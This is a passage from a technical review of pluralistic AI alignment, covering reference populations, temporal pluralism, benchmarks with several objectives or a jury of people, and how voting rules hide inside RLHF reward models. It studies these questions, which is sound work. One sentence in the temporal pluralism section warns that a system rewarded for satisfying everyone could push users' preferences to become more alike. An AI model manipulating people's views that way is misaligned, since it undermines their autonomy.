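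These replacements also remove the link to actual communities. Pollsters can count registered Democrats, but no census records how many people a Public Health Steward represents. A weighted average of personas may match a survey closely by chance, but the weights don't measure anything. Equal weights don't solve this, since splitting one perspective into two similar personas would double its influence.

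### The reference population as a second dimension

Wu and Bodhwani's main revision is to require anyone claiming pluralism to name a reference population, the people whose judgments decide whether the model has succeeded. In the roadmap, only the distributional definition requires one. The Overton definition mentions "significant swaths of the population" but doesn't specify which population, and a steering attribute can be a school of philosophy that few living people follow. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between studies that treat a population as a whole, those that compare countries or regions, and those that use subgroups defined by characteristics such as age or religion. A sample from one country counts as a whole population unless the study uses geography to steer or compare.

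They show why the choice matters with an invented example. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and the model gets each group exactly the wrong way round. Applied to car-free streets, the figures are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who say "expand" | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

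The overall match is perfect because the two errors cancel. Any model that outputs "expand" with probability p when answering for one group and 1 − p when answering for the other will match the total. A city could still use such a model to predict a referendum if turnout were equal, but a planner using it to find which neighborhoods would object would send the consultation team to the wrong ones.

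Wu and Bodhwani present the example as a mathematical possibility. Milder errors do occur in real models, such as the exaggerated group differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found after post-training.

Testing every group separately could remedy this, but it quickly leaves too few people in each group. In a simple random survey of 1,000 people, a 50% result has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the same respondents are split into 20 equal groups, the margin for each group is about 14 points, so many apparent differences between groups will be noise. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting group sizes and uncertainty, and giving results for the worst-served group alongside the average.

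Of 70 works available by October 14, 2026, they judged that 29 both pursued one of the three forms and tested it against a named reference population. Some did so in more than one way, so crossing the two dimensions gives 38 entries in their count of pluralism research.

| | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

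The zeros in the Overton row mean that no eligible work examines whether a model covers the views considered reasonable by people in, say, Indonesia, or by older Americans. The zero in the steerable row is less informative, because steering usually involves selecting a group or perspective within a population. The largest category among the 41 excluded works contains 16 that pursue a form of pluralism without specifying whose views count, including VISPA and the roadmap itself.

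The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because a single coder made the assignments, and some are hard to reconcile. The Overton row includes Fu and colleagues, whose training data come from ValuePrism, but leaves out Modular Pluralism, whose Overton test uses the same source. Fu and colleagues also tested their models on OvertonBench questions, which may explain the difference. Counting Modular Pluralism and VITAL would raise the Overton total from four to six, but both would probably go in the whole-population column, so the gap for countries and subgroups would remain.

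### Is temporal pluralism a fourth form?

Wu and Bodhwani keep the original three forms, but other researchers have proposed additions. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024), a position paper from the first Pluralistic Alignment workshop, proposes temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. Temporal pluralism is meant for systems that make a series of decisions for a group when each decision will please only some members.

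Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. Suppose each friend likes a different cuisine and each dinner suits exactly one of them. After every ten dinners, an evaluator counts how many dinners have suited each friend so far and multiplies the five counts together. This product is called Nash welfare, a standard welfare function, which is a formula that combines individuals' utilities into one number to maximize. The final score is the product of the results from all the evaluator's checks. All the schedules below end with four suitable dinners for each friend.

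| Suitable dinners, first ten | Suitable dinners, second ten | First check | Second check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 1,024 | 12,288 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

The score penalizes making someone wait too long, even if the assistant makes up for it later. The score also depends on when the evaluator checks. Checking only at the end would rate the three schedules equally. Checking after every dinner would give every possible schedule a score of zero, because the first dinner leaves four friends with nothing. In general, the scheme has three parts: a measure of how well each person has fared so far, a function that combines these measures across people and times, and a filter that selects the times to check.

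Klassen and colleagues point out that satisfying each person a fair fraction of the time is close to distributional pluralism. An assistant can still achieve one without the other. If it chose among the five cuisines at random, with equal chances, its probabilities would match the distribution of the friends' tastes perfectly. Yet in 48% of cases, at least one friend would get no suitable dinner in the first ten, and the score would be zero. A fixed rota gets the top score but fails the distributional definition, because it offers one cuisine with certainty on any given evening.

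Temporal pluralism is therefore a separate requirement, but it looks more like a fairness rule than a fourth form. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith had already published the formal scheme with a colleague as a "fairness scheme", and the position paper adopts it under a new name. How schedules score also depends on the welfare function. If the evaluator adds the counts instead of multiplying them, every schedule of twenty dinners scores the same, including one that always goes to the same friend's favorite restaurant. Wu and Bodhwani don't discuss temporal pluralism, but they place other proposals about aggregation and fairness outside the three forms, and it seems to belong with those.

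It may still be the more useful idea for decisions that bind a whole group. A city has to decide how to use its streets, and it can't do that just by listing residents' views or simulating their answers. Closing some streets to cars only at weekends would be a kind of temporal pluralism.

The range of reasonable answers also shifts as opinions change, which complicates the original forms. Klassen and colleagues warn that an AI system could cause some of that change. People with similar preferences are easier to satisfy together, so a system rewarded for satisfying everyone could have an incentive to make their preferences more alike. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* adds that a scoring guide that counts as pluralistic for one population of evaluators may not for another. It proposes "repair", which concerns how a model deals with disagreement during a conversation, as a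 further layer of evaluation for existing methods.

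## Benchmarks with several objectives or a jury of people

Most benchmarks for language models produce one score, and that score reflects a decision about which qualities and whose judgments count most. Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark pluralistic if it has more than one objective and measures each separately. They define three classes: multi-objective, trade-off steerable and jury-pluralistic.

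### Ranking by Pareto improvement

Let o₁, …, oₙ be objectives, each of which gives a model a number. Model M₁ is a **Pareto improvement** on M₂ if

oᵢ(M₁) ≥ oᵢ(M₂) for every i, and oⱼ(M₁) > oⱼ(M₂) for at least one j.

In a multi-objective benchmark, the evaluator publishes every model's score on every objective. The top of the leaderboard is the Pareto frontier, the set of models on which no other model is a Pareto improvement. Take three invented models:

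| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.7 |

B is a Pareto improvement on C, so A and B form the frontier. Choosing between them requires a commensurating function f, which combines the scores into one number. With equal weights, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.70. If helpfulness gets more than 60% of the weight, A scores higher. Sorensen and colleagues accept such functions as long as the evaluator states them and also publishes the separate scores, so that others can try different weights. In ordinary alignment training, the data mixture and raters' vague preferences implicitly set the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

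Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, applied the idea to votes collected up to July 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two responses without knowing which models wrote them. They treated five kinds of task, such as code and mathematics, as objectives, and scored each model on each objective by its average win rate against the others. They kept the 35 models that had at least one vote against every other model in every task, and only three were on the frontier. In a smaller dataset on web search, with nine objectives, five of the eight models were on the frontier. Adding objectives makes it harder for one model to dominate another, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the frontier can become too large to guide a choice.

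Shan and colleagues remove a model only if another beats it on every objective, so a model that ties on even one objective can stay on the frontier. The roadmap's definition could remove more models from the frontier but could not add any. Their main contribution is a method that stops testing a model once it is clear whether the model belongs on the frontier. In simulations that drew on the recorded votes, methods that spread comparisons evenly needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many comparisons. This makes benchmarks with many objectives more practical. But the objectives are tasks, not values, and each task's score pools all the voters, so a model could reach the frontier by pleasing the same majority on every task.

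### Scoring a model on many trade-offs

Models A and B each occupy one fixed point. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between such points on request. Let F be a set of commensurating functions and M_f the model when steered toward f. The model is steerable to F if f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′) for all f and f′ in F, meaning that no other instruction would have served f better. Sorensen and colleagues suggest the score

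Σ f(M_f), summed over every f in F.

Suppose F contains two functions, one giving helpfulness 80% of the weight and the other giving harmlessness 80%. Model B, which ignores instructions, scores 0.72 + 0.78 = 1.50. A steerable model that behaves like A for the first function and like B for the second scores 0.82 + 0.78 = 1.60. However, a model that always scored 0.9 on both objectives would get 1.80, even though it couldn't change its behavior. It would also meet the definition of steerability, because f(M_f) and f(M_f′) are equal when instructions make no difference. The sum therefore reflects both ability and steerability. An evaluator could separate them by also reporting how far the sum exceeds the model's best score with one fixed behavior, which is 0.10 for the steerable model and zero for the other two.

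In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind. Adams and colleagues later built two, which score a model by how close it comes to a target profile, even an undesirable one. The roadmap's sum is instead based on the assumption that more of each objective is better.

An evaluation in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) matches the formula more closely. It gives a model eleven weightings of two objectives, from 0% and 100% to 100% and 0%, scores the responses with a reward model for each objective, and averages the weighted scores. This average is the roadmap's sum divided by eleven. The table compares versions of Llama 2 7B on harmlessness and helpfulness. The scores are in the reward models' units, so only the differences between them matter.

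| Method | How it follows a trade-off | Average score | Score on the worst-served trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Merges models trained on one objective each | 0.976 | 0.293 |
| Bone Soups | Merges models trained on mixed objectives | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Puts target scores in the prompt | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | Adjusts parameters inside the model | 0.766 | 0.315 |
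| MAESTRO | Puts the weights in the prompt | 1.320 | 0.760 |

MAESTRO is Lee and colleagues' own method. Its prompts begin with phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and its training focuses on the trade-offs the model currently handles worst. When a user asked which animals to hunt for fun, the trained model listed some at 100% helpfulness, added advice about licenses at 50%, and refused at 100% harmlessness. MAESTRO took about 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each trade-off. On summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original post, it had the third-best average score.

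MAESTRO stayed ahead on the first task when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, so its lead probably didn't come only from exploiting the original reward models. Rewards-in-Context did much worse under the new scores. Still, this is one team's test of its own method on a 2023 model, and other developers have no common leaderboard for comparing their results.

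The sum also leaves out effects outside the listed objectives. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by asking models to rewrite texts. They tracked reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, and compared the change each user wanted with the change the model made. Their side-effect score is 0 if the text moves only in the requested direction and 1 if none of the movement is in that direction. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best models they tested, had a median of 0.72. A model gets about that score if it makes the requested change and an equally large unrequested one. Training a smaller model to reduce its steering errors helped, but side effects remained.

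### Welfare functions for a jury

Jury-pluralistic benchmarks replace abstract objectives with people. Each juror jᵢ assigns a utility to a response y to a query x, and a welfare function w combines the utilities:

w(x, y) = w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y)).

The evaluator collects each juror's ratings of the model separately, then combines them into a score with a welfare function, w. The jury can be a representative sample of a country, or a group chosen to give certain people more influence. For example, the designers of a moderation system might fill the jury with people who often face harassment online.

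The mathematics comes from welfare economics, which studies how to judge a society by its members' well-being. Sorensen and colleagues use a family of functions with a parameter α ≥ 0 that sets the aversion to inequality:

w_α = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)) for α ≠ 1, and w₁ = (j₁ × … × jₙ)^(1/n).

The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same formula in 1970 to measure income inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, which utilitarians favor. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the Nash welfare in the restaurant example. As α grows without limit, it approaches the utility of the worst-off juror, which followers of the philosopher John Rawls want to maximize. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists the same three cases among the standard welfare functions for machine learning.

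Suppose three jurors give one response utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

| α | Welfare function | Response 1 (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Response 2 (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean | **0.63** | 0.57 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.43 | **0.56** |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 0.25 | **0.56** |
| ∞ | Minimum | 0.10 | **0.50** |

The ranking reverses just below α = 0.4, so even a mild aversion to inequality favors response 2. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest counting the jurors whose utility exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, response 2 satisfies all three jurors and response 1 only two, but at 0.7, response 1 still satisfies two and response 2 none. Someone has to choose how to combine the jurors' utilities, and a jury-pluralistic benchmark makes that choice visible.

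### Where the idea came from

The word "jury" comes from jury learning, a method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. Gordon later co-authored the roadmap. Ordinary classifiers learn one label per item, such as whether a comment is toxic, and that label is usually the majority vote of annotators. In jury learning, the developer chooses the jury's members and their proportions, and a model predicts how each juror would label the item. The developer can then choose a different jury, which may change the verdict, without collecting new labels.

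Sorensen and colleagues took the w_α family from a 2022 study by Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a language model to write statements that a group could agree on. The DeepMind system used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would endorse a candidate statement, then combined the predictions with a welfare function. People preferred the resulting statements to those written by individual participants. A jury suits this setting well because the group needs a single text.

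Twitter's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts, uses a different rule. Its algorithm infers from past ratings which users tend to disagree, and favors notes that both sides find helpful. A note that one side loves and the other rejects usually fails, however large the first side is, so the rule is closer in spirit to taking the minimum of the two sides' ratings than the mean.

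### Recent benchmarks with only some of the parts

Few benchmarks from 2025 or 2026, if any, seem to measure individual people's utilities and score models by an explicit welfare function over those utilities. OvertonBench comes close, since it counts the groups of raters whose average rating of an answer reaches a threshold.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes an evaluation with an explicit egalitarian objective, but its jurors are simulated. It takes issues and opinions from the Habermas Machine, an earlier DeepMind project on group deliberation. The researchers give Llama 3.1 8B each participant's opinion in turn and compute the perplexity of a proposed consensus statement, which measures how unlikely the wording is under the model. The statement's score is the highest perplexity for any participant, and lower is better. Suppose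 one statement has perplexities of 6, 8 and 25, and another has 14, 15 and 16. The first has the lower average, but the second has the better score because its highest perplexity is 16. A good score doesn't establish that the participants would agree, because a language model can assign a high probability to a sentence that the person it imitates would reject.

Other benchmarks use similar terms for different things. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) takes the median of five language models' ratings of the harm in medical answers. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has models distribute tasks among simulated recipients, and finds that most of the 20 models it tested favored total output even when this caused severe inequality. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) applies utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian welfare functions to the players in a game. In the game of Chicken, mutual cooperation might give each player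 3 points, while an outcome where one player concedes gives that player 1 and the other 5. The utilitarian total is 6 either way, but Nash and Rawlsian welfare are higher under mutual cooperation. These benchmarks test how AI systems judge or allocate, and none measures how well a response serves a group of people who disagree about it.

### Values that cannot be traded off

Using a commensurating function means assuming that some amount of one value can make up for a loss of another. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers who accept value pluralism reject this assumption, and that trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with these philosophers' view.

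A well-known argument for incommensurable values starts with two options, neither of which seems better, such as a kind reply to a grieving person and a franker one. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the kind reply, such as a better choice of word, would make it the better of the two, but often it doesn't seem to. The replies would then be neither equal nor ranked, and no pair of numbers could represent that, because two numbers are always either equal or ordered.

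This objection doesn't apply to multi-objective benchmarks, since finding a Pareto improvement requires no exchange rate between values. It is more serious for trade-off steerable benchmarks. Their defenders could answer that f describes what a user has decided to prioritize, not what the values are really worth. F can also include a rule that ranks models by honesty and uses kindness only to break ties. But no function in F can represent a user's refusal to compare two options. Jury-pluralistic benchmarks have the same limitation, because every juror has to give each response a single numerical score.

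### Utilities on different scales

Jurors may also use the numbers differently. Suppose the third juror in the table has the same feelings but uses a scale twice as wide, reporting 0.2 and 1.0 instead of 0.1 and 0.5. Response 2 now has the higher mean, by 0.73 to 0.67. The ranking by geometric mean doesn't change, because both products double. But if the juror instead adds 0.4 to each original number, reporting 0.5 and 0.9, response 1 has the higher geometric mean, by 0.74 to 0.69, while the ranking by mean is the same as with the original numbers. Large enough changes of either kind can reverse the ranking by minimum. Choosing a welfare function therefore includes choosing which comparisons between people to trust. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 prevents one fanatic from outweighing the rest with a huge number, a danger Sorensen and colleagues see in utilitarian functions, but a 0.5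 can still mean different things to different people.

Some researchers use only comparisons, so they don't need utilities that mean the same thing for everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) looks for rankings of models that fairly represent large, cohesive factions of voters, so that a user who tries the top few is more likely to find a suitable one. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, replace the ranking with a set of winning models and guarantees about their win rates across annotators.

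The drawback is that votes don't show how strongly each juror prefers a response. In the table, two of three jurors prefer response 1. They would vote the same way if the third juror's utilities were 0.7 and 0.75, and response 1 would then win under the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. An evaluator with only the votes couldn't tell the two situations apart. Most of the alignment methods in Halpern and colleagues' survey have the same limitation, because they use only the share of people who prefer each response.

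### Data for each juror

Sorensen and colleagues consider the amount of data needed to estimate each juror's utilities the main limitation of jury-pluralistic benchmarks. The amount needed depends on α. Suppose 100 jurors all have a true utility of 0.6 for a response, and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the estimates will typically be within about 0.01 of the true value. The minimum will average about 0.35, because it is the estimate that falls furthest below the true value. With 1,000 jurors, it will average about 0.28. Adding jurors without collecting more data on each therefore makes an egalitarian score less accurate, and a model could appear to fail someone when it serves everyone equally well.

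Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping jurors by characteristics such as nationality. Averaging within groups reduces the noise, but the minimum score is then that of the worst-served group, and it doesn't reflect a badly served person within a satisfied group. Smaller groups hide fewer such people, but their averages are noisier. Training may have to use models of jurors because it needs far more judgments than people can supply. For evaluation, Sorensen and colleagues would ideally have human annotators check the results.

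## What social choice axioms show about learning from feedback

A jury-pluralistic benchmark has an explicit rule for combining people's judgments, but it only scores finished models. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose such a rule for training too.

Ideally, the rule would take account of everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals, whom other people would have to represent. Nobody can survey all these stakeholders, so a developer might draw a representative sample, as the organizers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect evaluators or delegate their say to someone they trust.

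Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be natural and usable but would tell the developer nothing about their values. Free-text comments are natural and informative but harder to train on. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting evaluators choose their own format and using a language model to turn their feedback into ratings. They also worry that developers who "correct" feedback for people's cognitive biases could end up removing inconvenient opinions.

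### Two designs for collective choice

In ordinary RLHF, one evaluator ranks each set of responses, and the reward model learns from all the evaluators' pooled rankings. Conitzer and colleagues propose a method they call reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, in which a jury of several people ranks the same responses. A voting rule merges the jury's rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking.

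For the 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle, the reward model would learn from a different ranking under each of three common rules:

| Rule | Collective ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | C has 25 points, B has 24 and A has 20 |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | C has the fewest first places (6) and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | Dropping the narrowest majority (A over B) leaves B over C and C over A |

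A merged ranking has a drawback for pluralism because it omits how closely people were divided. Under ranked pairs, the reward model would learn that B beats C but not that the vote was 13 to 10. In another version of the design, which keeps more information, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then generates simulated evaluators who represent the stakeholders. A welfare function combines their predicted ratings into the reward.

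The other design, simulated collective decisions, uses the predicted ratings to elect a winning response. The developer can train the language model to imitate the winners or hold a simulated election for every prompt. Holding an election each time would take a lot of computation, because 20 candidate responses and 100 simulated evaluators require 2,000 predicted ratings per prompt. A rule that elects several winners could supply a bulleted list of typical answers.

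Conitzer and colleagues didn't test any of these designs. All of them except the merged ranking depend on predicting individuals' judgments accurately, and personalized reward models such as PAL have done little better than shared ones on data from real people. The merged ranking doesn't require these predictions, but it needs several people to judge every set of responses.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

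Developers who train a reward model on people's choices between responses use a voting rule, even if they never chose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when there is "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. A response's Borda count here is the average share of people who prefer it to another response picked at random. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

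Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Where the training loss is lowest, a small change to any one score cannot reduce it further. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives, for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z),

where both averages are over the responses z that y might face. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's Borda count. Since the predicted win rate rises with r(y), a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation is much older than RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace it back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

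Training a reward model on all the comparisons in the 23-voter example would give C a score of about 0.12, B 0.06 and A −0.17. The reward model would predict that 51% of people prefer C to B, when only 43% do. If the language model started out equally likely to give A, B or C, and the weight on reward, β, were 20, RLHF would make it give C about 76% of the time and B almost all the rest.

Cleaning the data by keeping only the majority's label for each pair changes the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley-Terry training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Here A, B and C win one contest each, so all three would get the same score, whereas C wins when all the labels are kept.

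*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favorable result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. But the "majority" on each pair is then just that evaluator, who may disagree with most of the public.

Borda count has the advantage of favoring responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people, though Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that Borda count ranks responses by their average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every response.

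Learning from feedback can go wrong when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Suppose 80% of users mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, and rate answers without it 0.5 and answers with it 0.4. The other 20% need the information and rate answers without it 0 and answers with it 1. Mentioning the grant gives higher average utility (0.52 against 0.40), but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out.

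Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 23-voter example, C beats B by one point. If two of the nine voters whose real ranking is B, C, A ranked C last instead, C would drop to 23 points and their favorite, B, would win with 24. If all nine did this, their last choice, A, would win with 29 points.

No reasonable voting rule entirely removes the incentive to misreport preferences, but some do better in particular settings. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 when two others give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the mean from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. Paid contractors have little reason to misreport strategically, so the risk is probably greater when a company trains on feedback from its users.

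### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't replace Borda count with a better rule. Their method, distributional preference learning, tries to detect where hidden context matters by giving each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is

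Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

A wide range of scores suggests that people disagree about a response or judged it by different criteria. The developer can then choose cautiously by comparing low percentiles instead of means. Suppose a helpful but dangerous answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The dangerous answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −1.3, which is lower than the refusal's −0.2.

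The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models didn't indicate which criterion applied to each pair. The table shows how often each model rated a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and how often it matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

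| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, judged by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, judged by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself, and the improvement came from the cautious choice. The method detected the conflict between the criteria, though. In the version with standard deviations, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained only on helpfulness, 77% when they trained only on harmlessness, and 53% when they combined the two.

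The experiment used two sets of labeling instructions, not groups of people with different values, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the results. Choosing by the 1st percentile is cautious, but it also involves a value judgment, because it comes close to maximizing the utility of the worst-off person. On abortion, it would probably favor an evasive answer that nobody hates.

### Near-duplicate responses

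A response's Borda count depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. Social choice theorists call near-identical options clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding one doesn't change the result. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so clones arise naturally in RLHF.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard Bradley-Terry training is not robust to clones. Their example has three types of people, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, and three responses with these win rates:

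| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda total | Borda total after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

At first a has the highest total, so it gets the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of c creates another comparison that b usually wins and a usually loses, which moves b into first place even though nobody's opinion has changed.

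Procaccia and colleagues solve this by weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then share roughly the weight that the original had alone. If c and its copy each count half in the table, a's total is 1.59 again and b's is 1.50. They proved that this weighted training is robust to clones, provided that people's rewards change gradually between similar responses.

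They also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris" and had GPT-4o-mini play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under weighted training, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers built the dataset to demonstrate the problem and say it does not show how common the problem is.

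The developer still has to define similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for a given way of representing responses as points and measuring the distances between them. Two answers on abortion that differ by a single "not" might lie close together even though they have opposite meanings.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

One of Arrow's conditions, called unanimity or Pareto optimality, was that the group should prefer A to B if everyone does. Borda count satisfies this axiom. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a Bradley-Terry model can violate it if the reward model has to be linear, meaning that it scores a response by multiplying each of the response's features by a weight and adding up the results.

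A numerical version of their construction uses six responses with two features each. Each response without a prime has a near-copy with one.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Suppose 60% of people give feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 3. From best to worst, they rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other 40% dislike feature 1 and don't care about feature 2, so they rank the responses c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it has 0.05 more of feature 2 and the minority because it has less of feature 1.

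Bradley-Terry training on all these preferences gives the features weights of about 0.22 and 0.09. Most comparisons involve large differences in feature 1, which the majority likes, so its weight is positive and fairly large. Under those weights, c′ scores below c. The training data already includes everyone's complete ranking, so more data of the same kind would not help. The model also fails to match the majority's ranking, which weights of 1 and 3 would have reproduced exactly.

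The general proof works the same way. Ge and colleagues first find the weights that best fit three main responses, then add copies so close to them that the weights hardly change. They place c′ in a direction that both groups like but the fitted weights penalize. The proof covers many convex loss functions besides Bradley-Terry's. Training on majority labels would make the model follow the majority's ranking when a linear model can express that ranking. But no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority.

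Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that some set of weights could rank there. It excludes any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and did not try to outperform RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since proposed a practical algorithm that, on synthetic and real data, violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley-Terry training.

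Real reward models usually learn their features along with the weights, and a large network is far more flexible than two numbers allow. Halpern and colleagues cite a later proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure beyond linear models to richer ones. However, these proofs don't establish how often the failure happens in practice.

### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Even a reward model that respected every unanimous preference could serve people badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between two responses with probability

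P(y preferred to y′) = σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))).

η, which the paper calls β, measures how consistently people choose the response with the higher utility for them. With η = 10, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 1 almost always does. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

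A group of 21 people with η = 10 illustrates the main idea. One person gets a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The other 20 get 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. When a is compared with another response, the first person nearly always picks a, while each of the other 20 is very slightly more likely to pick the alternative. These preferences almost exactly cancel out, so a wins about half of its comparisons, like every other response. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 average for each of the others. If each person makes only one comparison, a voting rule cannot identify a from the data, and with many responses it is unlikely to pick a by chance.

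In general, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is 1.3 for η = 2 and 5.0 for η = 10. Sharper choices give a worse result, even though they contain less noise, because the noise carries information about how much people care. Someone who is nearly indifferent will often choose the response they like less. If everyone always chose their favorite, mild and intense preferences would look the same.

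The KL penalty limits how far RLHF can move a model from its starting point. Without this penalty, RLHF's distortion is more than D and at most D². The proof of the upper limit bounds the curve σ with straight lines, because average win rates would determine average utilities if σ were linear. Borda count requires this step twice, which is why D is squared.

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η when the KL penalty is used. Suppose people mostly compare responses a and b with a third response, c, that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits the comparisons with c well and may put a and b in the wrong order. The penalty prevents the trained model from giving c often, so it chooses between a and b using that faulty order. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well against any rival policy instead of fitting scores, has a distortion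 of at most D.

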